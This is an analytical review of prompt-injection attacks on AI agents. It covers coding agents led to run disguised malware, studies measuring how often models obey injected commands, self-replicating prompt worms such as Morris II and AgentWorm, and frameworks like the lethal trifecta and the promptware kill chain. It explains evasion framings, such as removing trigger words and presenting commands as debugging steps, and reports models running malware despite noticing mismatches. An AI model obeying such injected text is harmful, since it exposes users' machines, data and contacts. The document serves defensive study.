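Under a stricter setting, the agent would have needed the user's approval to run the checker. AI Now's researchers doubt that this would help much, because people who approve dozens of commands an hour stop reading them. Even an attentive user might have agreed, since running a security checker is close to what she had asked for. A sandbox would have contained the program unless the program could escape. The researchers point to recent flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but they didn't attempt an escape.

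Some runs are more worrying because the models noticed reasons to be suspicious and ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files did not belong to the official version of geopy, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match the source code that supposedly produced it. A human reviewer who spotted either mismatch would probably have stopped.

AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but doesn't count the failures, so the success rate is unknown. The researchers also developed the attack against Sonnet 4.6 until it worked, although it then worked unchanged on the other models. They published a version with a harmless program so that others could check the result. They informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, and they don't report a fix. Both companies have released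 newer models since July.

AI Now also opposes the rapid adoption of AI for cyber defence and argues that better models can't solve the problem. One successful attack isn't enough to establish that, but it shows that the problem still existed in the summer of 2026.

### Studies that counted

A demonstration needs to succeed only once. Two studies from 2025 ran enough attempts to give percentages, though the percentages mean different things.

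Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) used real malware in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They set up two virtual machines, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and built simple agents that could run commands on the victim's machine. The malware was Meterpreter, a remote-control program that, like Sliver, is used in security testing. The injected text contained the whole program in encoded form, with instructions to decode it and run it in the background. The agent therefore had no download to refuse, and a network filter had none to block, although the program still had to connect to the attacker's machine.

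The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. When the attacker typed the malicious prompt himself, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the malware. When the prompt was hidden as white text on a white background in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an innocent question, 15 ran it (83.3%). All 15 also answered the question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

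These figures are shares of models, not of attempts. Each model received six versions of the prompt, up to three times each, and Lupinacci and colleagues counted it as vulnerable if the malware ran even once. If a model runs the malware with independent probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 18 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁸. A model that ran it on one attempt in ten would have about an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable. The chance of at least one success may be what matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a user who wants to know the risk from one poisoned document needs the rate per attempt.

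In a third arrangement, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent to run. All 18 models ran the malware in this test, including the three that had refused it in the document test. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. That may be true, but the second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received, so it isn't very surprising that it ran the command.

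The researchers gave their agents minimal system prompts to measure the models' own resistance. Commercial agents such as Claude Code and Copilot add their own rules and checks, which is another reason the results don't directly measure the risk to people who use them.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the commercial products Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Their system, AIShellJack, injected text into rule files, which are instruction files that developers often download from strangers and add to their projects. It then opened one of the products, asked the agent to tidy up the project's code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran in the next three minutes.

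Liu and colleagues wrote 314 injections. Each described an action from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of commands that companies use to test whether their security software detects attacks. The actions included listing files, creating user accounts and downloading files. None of them was malware, though malware does many of the same things. Across five projects, Cursor ran the attacker's command in 66.9% to 84.1% of attempts. For command-and-control techniques, it did so in 68 of 85 attempts. The researchers also compared editors and models on one of the projects.

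| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini did worse than Claude in Cursor but better in Copilot. A success rate therefore applies to a model in a particular editor, and it is risky to quote one for the model alone.

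The scoring was lenient, counting an attempt as a success if the agent's commands overlapped enough with the expected one, even if the action didn't finish. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the agent had done everything the attacker wanted in about nine in ten successes, so a stricter rule would have lowered the success rates only a little.

Two choices in the set-up matter more. Liu and colleagues switched on automatic approval in both editors, so no user had to approve the agent's actions. They say that many developers work this way. They also put the injection in a file that the agent is supposed to obey, which makes the attacker's task much easier than it is with the stray web injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested.

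Both studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, which their developers have since replaced. Friendly Fire tested newer models but didn't count how often the attack succeeded. The high percentages, including the 84% figure, therefore don't show how often current agents run malware.

### Why a routine request may need no jailbreak

The model's safety training did little to prevent most of these attacks, because opening a page, downloading a file, changing its permissions, running it and installing a package are all ordinary steps in software work. Many legitimate projects have a README with instructions to run a setup script, and a coding agent that refused to follow them would be of little use.

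Whether the action is harmful depends on where the file comes from and what it contains. The model often has access to neither, but it does have access to the wording, which the attacker controls. Claude responded differently to a command-line download and a "support tool" even though the program was the same, which fits this explanation.

Liu and colleagues found more systematic evidence. They removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration" from the original descriptions when writing their injections, because these words would have triggered the models' safety training. They also presented each command as a required debugging step. In a smaller test with 20 injections, removing parts of this framing reduced the number of successes to one in one version and zero in another. Changing the user's request made hardly any difference.

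The agent therefore somewhat resists a bare instruction in a rule file, and the attacker needs to give a plausible reason for the command, but it can be one that a colleague might give. NVIDIA, whose researchers presented a similar attack on developers' machines in August 2025, attributes such attacks to models' training to be helpful combined with agents' growing autonomy.

Lupinacci and colleagues' malware is harder to fit into this account. A long block of encoded text that an agent must decode and run in the background doesn't look like routine setup, and some models recognised it as malicious. Five of them still ran it when the attacker asked directly. The researchers attribute this to the prompt's urgent tone and to the agent having a tool for the task. In those five cases the injection was also a jailbreak, because it overcame an objection the model had already raised.

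Better recognition of malicious text would help against prompts like these, but it would help less against a README that recommends a security checker, because the same recommendation would be good advice in a legitimate project.

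## Can injected instructions spread from one AI system to another?

Injected instructions have spread from one AI system to another in tests. Researchers have made models copy injected text into emails and messages that other models then read, and in one simulation the copying continued for 20 steps. Most of these experiments ran on systems the researchers had set up for the purpose.

### What a self-copying prompt needs

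In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested a mock-up email assistant, which forwarded an injection to other people in the address book. For such a chain to continue, a model has to read the injection, follow it, and write it where another vulnerable model will read it.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, call this kind of text an "adversarial self-replicating prompt". If a model G receives an input in which the prompt x stands between other pieces of text, w and y, its output contains x again:

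G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

The symbol ‖ means that one text follows another, and the payload is whatever else the attacker wants the model to write. The output contains the same instructions, so the next model that receives it will copy them again if it follows them.

How far copies of an injection can spread depends on the channel that carries them. An injection that spreads through messages between agents in one application may never leave that application. Email carries it between users, who may work for different companies. A code repository carries it to any developer whose coding agent reads the project.

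### Morris II

Cohen and colleagues published their experiment in March 2024. They named it Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. They wrote an email assistant and connected it to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The assistant stored all the user's mail in a database. When a new email arrived, it looked up the most similar stored emails and pasted them into the model's prompt as background, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

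The attacker emails the prompt to a user, whose assistant stores the email. When another person writes to that user, the assistant may retrieve the attacker's email as background for its reply. The model then includes the prompt in the reply, along with phone numbers and addresses from the user's other mail. The recipient's assistant stores this reply and can infect others in the same way.

When the assistant retrieved more emails, it was more likely to include the poisoned one, but Gemini Pro was less likely to copy the prompt inside it. With 5 to 15 emails, the assistant retrieved the poisoned email for only 5–10% of incoming messages, but Gemini copied the prompt every time the email was retrieved. With 35 to 50 emails, the assistant retrieved it for 65–100% of messages, but Gemini copied the prompt and leaked data at most 30% of the time. The worm spread best with 20 to 30 emails, where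 Cohen and colleagues estimated that it would reach a new assistant once in every two to five emails received.

Those results came from only 50 emails in one researcher's account. For a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal mail is public, and a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, about 20% of its replies carried both the prompt and private data. The wording of the poisoned email greatly affected how often the assistant retrieved it. When the assistant retrieved 70% of its database, it found a version that began with an encyclopaedia paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that began with friendly greetings only 19.5% of the time. An attacker who knows where the victims work can therefore spread the worm more easily.

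The researchers also passed the prompt through chains of 20 employees, making sure that it reached each model. The models copied it more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step, but only 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. In a comparison of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt almost perfectly throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate dropped to 64%. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

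Morris II ran only in a laboratory, because Cohen and colleagues didn't want to release a worm. Their email assistant had no defences beyond the model's own. Its emails also had a block of instructions and a list of private details after the normal reply, so a user who read a draft before sending it would probably notice them. An attacker could hide the instructions, but the private details would still be visible.

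The private data went to the next recipient, not the attacker, which embarrasses the victims but delivers no malware. In tests of a filter, however, the researchers used a version that ended every email with a link to a malicious website, so it relayed the link to each new recipient as it spread.

### When a spread grows and when it dies out

A worm grows if each compromised assistant compromises more than one other on average. Epidemiologists use the same idea for diseases. Let k be the number of messages that a compromised assistant sends, r the share of them that another vulnerable assistant reads, and p the chance that this assistant obeys and re-sends the injection. The average number of new infections per infected assistant is then

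R = k × r × p

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each compromised assistant sends 20 messages and that vulnerable assistants read a quarter of them. If p = 0.1, then R = 0.5, so 100 compromised assistants lead to 50 more, then 25, and the spread eventually dies out. If p = 0.3, then R = 1.5, and each original infection leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round alone (1.5¹⁰). The formula applies only to the early stage, when messages rarely reach assistants that are already infected.

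| Illustrative case | k | r | p | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing spread | 20 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| A better-trained model obeys less often | 20 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A patch protects half of the vulnerable assistants | 20 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| A filter stops half of the outgoing copies | 10 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| The injection works on twice as many products | 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 |

Defences can therefore end an outbreak if they stop more than 1 − 1/R of the copies, which is a third if R = 1.5 and two thirds if R = 3. Differences between products also help, because a message produces no further copies if it reaches an assistant the injection doesn't work on. Even when R is above 1, a spread that starts from a single assistant can die out by chance. If R = 1.5 and each compromised assistant sends 20 independent messages, this happens about 40% of the time.

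Setting p to the 20% from the revised Morris II experiment gives R = 1, the boundary between growing and dying out. This is only a rough guide, since nobody has measured k or r for a real population of email assistants. The poisoned email also stays in the database, so k keeps rising until someone deletes the email, and a slow worm could still grow if nobody does.

Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's output with the emails it received, since a self-copying prompt has to appear in both. In the main test, it caught every copy and gave a false alarm about once in 66 emails. It was less accurate on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. Such an attacker might have the model reword the prompt each time, although rewording could damage the instructions. A filter that some attackers can evade would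 still be worth having in an outbreak with a low R.

### Agents within one application

In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari described a similar process among agents that work together, which they called "prompt infection". *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) explains that the malicious instructions travel in the messages agents send each other, so a weakness in one agent can affect the whole system. This was a research demonstration, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that it was limited to particular applications and attacks written by hand, and that the infection did not persist between sessions.

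Inside such an application, r can be close to 1, because the agents are supposed to read each other's messages. The value of p may be high too. All 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested ran malware when another agent passed them the command, though the test didn't require them to copy anything. But an application may contain only a few agents, so the infection soon runs out of new ones unless an agent can also write to the outside world.

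### AgentHopper and code repositories

Rehberger built AgentHopper in 2025 after finding flaws in several coding agents that let injected text run commands. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes how it spreads. A developer's agent reads an injection in a project, then downloads and runs a program. The program searches the developer's machine for other projects, writes the injection at the top of their source files and uploads the changes to GitHub. When another developer downloads one of those projects and has an agent work on it, the process repeats.

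The model therefore only has to start the program. The program copies the prompt, much as an ordinary computer virus copies itself, so a model's tendency to change text doesn't affect the copying. AgentHopper is also ordinary malware, so this demonstration combined execution and spread.

One piece of injected text contained separate instructions for GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and AWS Kiro (Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent), so each agent could follow the part that applied to it. This raises r in the formula, because a project that infects Copilot users can also infect Amp users, and developers are less protected by using different products.

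Rehberger used real products but tested only on his own repositories, and he made the program ask for approval before it changed each one. He does not report a rate of spread. The companies had fixed all the flaws by the time he published.

He found it worryingly easy to write the program with an AI's help. He mostly recommends ordinary security practices. A passphrase on the keys that developers use to upload code can stop a program from uploading changes by itself, and GitHub's branch protection can stop it from overwriting a project's main version. Both measures would work even if the agent always obeyed the injection.

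### ZombieAgent and live email

Researchers came close to demonstrating an email worm on a live product, Google's Gemini assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), they used an injection in an email's subject line to make the assistant leak the subject of another email through the web browser. They described how an attacker could use the same method to collect contacts and write to them, but they didn't run the worm.

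Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes an attack on ChatGPT that spreads by email. The attacker emails instructions for ChatGPT to a user who has connected it to Gmail. When the user asks for anything involving Gmail, ChatGPT reads the inbox and finds the instructions. It then collects email addresses and leaks them to the attacker's server by opening a series of prepared web addresses. The server sends the same malicious email to each leaked email address.

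Here too, the model does not copy the prompt, so Cohen and colleagues' filter would find no copy in ChatGPT's output, and the text reaches every victim unchanged. The attacker can also set k by choosing how many addresses to collect. But the spread relies on one server, so it stops if someone shuts down or blocks that server. The emails also don't come from the victim's own account, which should make them easier for a spam filter to catch than Morris II's replies to real correspondence.

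Radware reported the attack to OpenAI through Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the report. Radware mentions a "100% success rate" for an improved version of the attack, but doesn't say that this includes spreading to new victims, and it reports no chain of infected accounts. Its press release says only that one email could become the entry point to a "worm-like campaign". Radware sells protection against such attacks, but its test did work on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

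ZombieAgent's spread delivers no malware by itself, though the attacker's server could add a malicious link to the emails.

### Worms among agents in 2026

The most detailed experiment so far involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging apps. It can run commands, browse and manage files. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the project's own count of more than 40,000 active copies. Many of these agents join group chats with people and other agents, and they often treat what they read there much like a request from their owner.

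An infected agent sends a message to a shared chat. If another agent follows the instructions in it, that agent writes the attacker's instructions into its own AGENTS.md, the instruction file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent carries out the payload whenever it restarts and spreads the infection through its chats.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of passing the infection on. The infected agent could share a link to a web page, recommend a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or send the full text. They combined these with three payloads. One collected information about the machine, another wasted its computing power, and the third made the agent fetch new orders from the attacker's website, a technique called command and control.

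Across 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. The add-on succeeded most often, at 82%. Some models blocked the payload when it was due to run, but none reliably rejected the add-on. In separate tests, the infection passed through up to five agents in a row. The spread weakened mainly when models had to copy the text, because they changed it. Using a link avoids this problem, but the infection then depends on a web page that someone could take down.

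The trials used unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network, so the public was not at risk. The 63% figure is close to p in the formula. It does not measure growth, because the researchers placed the vulnerable agents in contact with each other. It is also probably higher than the chance of success for a single message, because an infected agent could try repeatedly and send persuasive follow-ups.

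OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but it is optional. Zhang and colleagues examined public configurations and found almost none with effective controls switched on. They also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed product, and infection rates were similar. This suggests that the worm does not depend on a coding error in OpenClaw.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, reports a worm that spreads between several agent products through files that persist across sessions, without anyone clicking or approving anything. Like AgentWorm, it ran in a controlled environment, and the researchers informed the developers. Together with AgentHopper, it makes the variety of products a less reliable defence.

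"AI worm" can also mean a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into other computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tests one in a contained virtual network. The targets don't need to run any AI, and the worm doesn't need to inject a prompt into them, so its success is evidence about models' hacking ability, not about whether assistants will copy an attacker's text.

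### Has a self-copying prompt spread among the public?

Researchers created all of these worms. In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still described Morris II as proof of feasibility, "not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems". The other studies don't report a public outbreak either.

Mycel Network's *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus* reports a public repository with instructions that make coding agents add hidden text to the code they write, for the next agent to read. If the description is accurate, someone planted the instructions to try to make them spread, but the repository's ten stars and single fork (a copy made by another user) are no evidence that they did. There are also real worms that target coding agents, such as Miasma, but SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026)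 describes a conventional worm made of code, not a self-copying prompt.

The researchers reply that the lack of an outbreak doesn't show that anything would prevent one. Cohen and colleagues wrote in their revised paper that nothing stopped attackers from releasing such worms. The Dustycloud post *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* predicts that the first worm will start among open-source projects that use AI to write or review code, then spread to systems whose owners never chose to use agents.

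Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that people should already treat such prompts as a form of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, including movement to other applications or users, and review 36 studies and incidents. In the abstract, they report that at least 21 attacks on real products went through four or more stages, but in the introduction they give the number as 15. Neither figure is a count of worms, because an attack can go through four stages without spreading.

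The sceptics' evidence is weaker than it looks, because a self-copying prompt needs many assistants that both read strangers' text and send messages without review, and these have only recently become common. If an assistant only drafts replies, its user has a chance to stop the prompt before each one is sent. But the researchers haven't shown that R exceeds 1 anywhere outside a test. To show that, they would need to know how many messages real agents send each other and how many of the recipients are vulnerable, which none of these experiments tells us. R is more likely to exceed 1 in OpenClaw's group chats than in ordinary email, because the agents there can post without their owners' approval and few of them appear to run in a sandbox.

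## What must be true of an application for an injection to do harm?

The same injected text can be harmless in one application and disastrous in another. An injection does harm only if five conditions hold, in this order:

1. The attacker's text reaches the model.
2. The model obeys it.
3. The application gives the model a tool that can do the harmful thing.
4. The model already has permission to use the tool, or gets it on asking.
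5. Nothing further along blocks the result.

In a relay, a person supplies the tool and the permission by clicking the link or running the command.

An attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's assistant for sales staff, met all five conditions in 2025. As Willison describes it, researchers from the security firm Noma typed instructions into a web form meant for potential customers. The text was stored in the customer database, and when an employee later asked the assistant about that enquiry, the assistant followed the instructions. It looked up the email addresses of sales leads and put them into an image URL. Salesforce blocked images from unapproved sites, but its approved list still included a domain that had expired. The researchers registered the domain, for $5 according to Brodt and colleagues, and the data arrived in their server's logs. Salesforce then corrected the list and added a stricter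 check on outgoing links, which addressed only the last condition.

For a single attempt, the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = a × o × t × g × (1 − b)

Here a is the chance that the text arrives, o the chance that the model then obeys, and g the chance that it has or gets permission. The value of t is 1 if a suitable tool exists and 0 if not, and b is the chance that a later safeguard stops the action. Better training lowers o, but an attacker can try again with new wording. Removing the tool sets t to zero, which makes the product zero whatever the attacker writes.

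Attackers can raise o by making their text look like part of the job, as in Friendly Fire, or by getting it into a source the user trusts. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections, includes a case where the injection came in a Skill (a package of instructions for an agent) that the user already trusted.

It can be hard to tell which tools and permissions an agent has, because one tool can often do the same thing as another. In November 2025, Willison reported a test by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. By default, the agent's file reader could not open files that a project keeps out of its shared code, and developers often store passwords in such files. The injected text contained a request for credentials from one of these files, so the model read the file through the command line instead. Antigravity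 also limited its browser to approved sites, but these included a service where anyone can collect incoming requests.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a shorter list of conditions. An attacker can steal a user's data if an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough to meet the third condition, because a web address can contain the stolen text. GitHub's official MCP server met all three conditions in one tool. It could read private repositories, read public issues, which anyone can write, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

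Willison advises removing one of the three, usually the outward channel. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison welcomed in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep injections out of the content ChatGPT reads.

The trifecta describes data theft, which is all Willison claimed for it. To run malware, an attacker needs untrusted content, a tool that can run code, permission to use that tool, and a way to get the payload onto the machine. The machine needn't hold private data, because malware can use even a newly rented server, which may have nothing worth stealing, to mine cryptocurrency or attack other computers. The attacker doesn't always need an outward channel, because the payload can arrive inside the injected text and needn't send anything back. Most attackers will still want a connection for downloads or new commands.

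Meta proposed a broader test, the Agents Rule of Two. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* reproduces it, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, so it includes running a program. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three abilities must be supervised.

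The rule still permits an agent to read strangers' text and run commands on a machine with nothing private on it. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, pointed out that this combination can do harm even without sensitive data, although Meta's diagram marks it as safe. He admitted that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

### One injected page in four applications

Suppose an attacker publishes a tutorial for a charting library. In one paragraph, he instructs any AI system reading it to install a "compatibility checker" (actually malware) from his site, send the user's recent messages to a "support" address, and recommend the checker to other people. Four applications read the page, and in each one the model follows the instructions as far as it can.

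| Application | What the model can do | Who or what can still stop it | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer without tools | Write text | The reader | The reader installs the malware by hand |
| Mail assistant | Read, search and send mail | The user, if the assistant shows drafts first | The attacker gets private mail, and the user's contacts get the malicious link |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | Run commands that the user approves | The user | The attacker controls the developer's computer |
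| Unattended coding agent with publishing credentials | Run commands and publish software | A sandbox or network filter, if there is one | Everyone who installs the next version gets the malware |

The summarizer can't install the checker, so this attack is a relay like CloudSEK's. It can still do harm, but only if the reader installs the checker.

The mail assistant receives the tutorial in a message from a colleague. It can't install anything either, but it has the whole lethal trifecta. Meta explains its rule with a similar case, in which a spam message tells an "Email-Bot" to forward the inbox to the attacker. In the charting example, the recommendation could do more harm than the theft, because it comes from the user's own account. Brodt and colleagues add that a compromised assistant can imitate its user's writing style, so recipients can't tell the message from a genuine one.

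When the coding agent asks for approval, the risk depends on whether the developer refuses. Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026, which Willison describes. In the test, 1,053 paid developers were given a coding session in which one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. That makes g about 0.86 in the formula, so the approval step removed about a seventh of the risk.

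Anthropic released this figure while making its automatic alternative to human approval the default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. People may also be less careful in a paid session than on their own computer. But a "compatibility checker" looks more innocent than a clearly dangerous command, so developers might refuse it even less often.

The unattended agent doesn't have this safeguard, and its publishing credentials let the harm spread much further. Malware can use them to release a new version of the developer's software, which her users will install because they trust her. Willison describes a weakness that exposed the publishing credentials of Cline, a coding agent. An anonymous attacker exploited the weakness to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw.

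David C says developers should judge the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. By that measure, giving a coding agent publishing credentials is a bigger change than replacing its model.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

Stopping the model from following untrusted instructions would be simpler than restricting its tools. Developers achieved something similar with SQL injection, the database attack after which Willison named prompt injection.

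SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website builds each query by inserting the text a visitor types in the search box. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name may get the database to run it and reveal the whole customer list. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as its value. The database then treats that text only as a value, even if it looks like a command.

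The comparison with SQL injection describes the weakness well, because in both cases a program mixes an outsider's text with instructions. But a language model can't receive that text as a separate value, as a database can, so David C calls the comparison dangerous. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published his post in December 2025, had been less pessimistic two years earlier. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), it said then that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future".

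David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore wants ordinary software with fixed rules to limit what the model can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may have to do without a language model for that task.

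One rule he likes came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A mail assistant reading a stranger's message then couldn't search the inbox or send anything, because the stranger can't either.

Limiting an agent to the privileges of whoever wrote the instructions it reads suits mail better than coding. A developer who asks an agent to install a library wants it to follow a stranger's setup instructions with her privileges. The agent can't do the job with only the stranger's privileges, but with hers it can also run the attacker's checker. Using a separate machine with no credentials would reduce the damage, but the developer will eventually want to use the code outside that machine.

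*Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), by the security company Kodem, makes a related objection to claims that no patch can solve prompt injection. It accepts that the model itself has no boundary between instructions and data, but argues that developers can build one around the model by restricting its tools, checking the values it passes to them and asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. David C's practical recommendations are much the same.

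SQL injection also shows how long such a change can take. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took about a decade of breaches to make better habits standard. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their software.

### The promptware kill chain

The five conditions describe what an application allows, while Brodt and colleagues describe how an attack develops once the text gets in. They use the "kill chain", which divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Their first version, in January 2026, had five stages, and the revised version, dated 10 February, has seven. The counts below come from the revised version's table of 36 studies and incidents.

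| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The injected text reaches the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gets past the model's safety training, usually by jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injection uses the model to find out which files, tools and services it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The injected text survives to affect later sessions | 17 |
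| Command and control | The model fetches new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications, users or machines | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the data, money or control he wanted | 36 |

An attack can skip stages. An attacker who knows which product he is targeting can write the prompt in advance, without reconnaissance. He may not need a jailbreak either if the request is routine.

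Command and control, however, requires the injected instruction to persist between sessions. A model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the application saves it and supplies it again. An attacker can inject an instruction to check a web page for orders, but the instruction disappears when the session ends. The attacker therefore has to get it saved somewhere the application will reload it from. The application must also be able to fetch text from the internet, or the new orders won't arrive.

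Rehberger demonstrated this with ChatGPT in October 2024. A web page led ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory, a feature that carries notes about the user into every new conversation. From then on, ChatGPT looked up a numbered GitHub issue, followed the instructions there and moved on to the next number, so Rehberger could change its behaviour by writing a new issue. The other case is Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot from January 2026. It persisted for only one session, during which Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server.

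Rehberger's attacks on Claude Computer Use and Devin aren't among the two, although both ended with the machine connected to his server. Sliver made that connection and could maintain it without the model.

### What the 36 cases show

Of the 36 cases, three are from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 21 from 2025 to January 2026. The table has 22 attacks with four or more stages, but the abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction gives 15. Thirteen of the 22 went through four stages and nine went through five, the most that any reached. Fifteen of them are from 2025 or January 2026, which matches the introduction's figure. The 22 include Morris II, which ran on an email assistant that its researchers wrote, so fewer than 22 were attacks on real products.

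The count depends on how strictly one defines a stage. An email in an inbox or a message in Slack counts as persistence because the assistant may retrieve it again later. If such messages didn't count, five cases would drop below four stages, leaving 17. The table lists CurXecute under privilege escalation, though the attacker got around Cursor's approval step rather than the model's safety training. In response to the first version, Kodem asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and these examples suggest that they might not.

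Brodt and colleagues say that attacks have steadily covered more of the chain. In their table, the average number of stages rises from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period. Most of that rise is between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on three cases. Researchers also choose which attacks to develop and publish, so the averages don't show how criminals' methods have changed.

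The move towards coding assistants is clearer. They account for none of the 15 cases from 2023 and 2024, but 7 of the 21 since. Brodt and colleagues explain that these assistants can run code and often have access to sensitive credentials. The table lists the AgentHopper worm and two attacks on Devin under other categories, and including them would raise the number to 10 of 21.

Almost all of the 36 cases are researchers' demonstrations. Only two might have had real victims:

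- **Freysa, November 2024.** Someone talked an AI agent into releasing about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The money was real, but Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to persuade the agent to give up the prize fund. The people who lost money had agreed to the contest.
- **ChatGPT Search, December 2024.** The Guardian tested whether hidden text on a page could influence ChatGPT's answers. The table lists only manipulated output as the result, but a note in the references says that hidden text led to a "documented cryptocurrency theft". It doesn't name a victim or an amount.

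There are therefore no cases with a confirmed victim who hadn't agreed to take part, or one if the note about the theft is right. Outside the 36, Brodt and colleagues also mention a theft from AIXBT, an AI trading agent, as an example of the financial harm promptware can do. But according to another headline in their references, the hacker had gained access to the agent's dashboard, which may have made an injection unnecessary.

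### Can a prompt itself be malware?

Brodt and colleagues define promptware as any input, including images and sound, that someone gives to a language-model application to trigger malicious activity through the application's permissions. They consider it a new class of malware because it can persist between sessions, receive commands, spread, and steal data or money. They name its types by outcome, as analysts do with ordinary malware. For example, they call a prompt that steals data an infostealer and one that steals cryptocurrency a cryptostealer.

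Kodem, which sells protection for AI applications, argues that "promptware" is an imprecise label because these attacks have no executable binary, persist only with some probability, and depend on people's workflows to spread. It also says the damage depends on permissions rather than code execution. Kodem would call the attacks exploits of agentic applications.

Most of these objections apply to ordinary malware too. A malicious macro in a Word document is text that another program interprets. Many email worms have relied on people opening attachments, and a virus in an account with few permissions can do little damage. A better reason to treat prompts differently is that Word runs a macro the same way each time, whereas a model may follow an instruction one time and refuse or misread it the next.

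Brodt and colleagues' own cases provide a stronger argument against the label. Five of the 36 ended in remote code execution. In the attacks on Claude and Devin, they say, the model served only as the entry point, and conventional malware carried out the rest of the attack. In these attacks, the attacker misused a trusted program to deliver ordinary malware. In 20 other cases, the outcome included data theft, and there too the attacker misused a trusted program, usually without installing any software.

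In a few cases, the prompt itself acts as malware. The instruction in ChatGPT's memory persisted across conversations and could receive new commands, and Morris II copied itself. It is reasonable to call these prompts malware even though they need a model to work, since malicious macros also need Word. The label could help with clean-up, because an investigator who looks only for suspicious programs would miss an instruction in an assistant's memory or in stored mail.

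If every malicious prompt counted as malware, any successful injection would deliver malware by definition, even if it only changed a summary. The term would then be no help in asking whether injections infect computers. For that question, it is more useful to keep the plain meaning of malware, harmful software, and treat self-copying and remotely controlled prompts as a borderline case.

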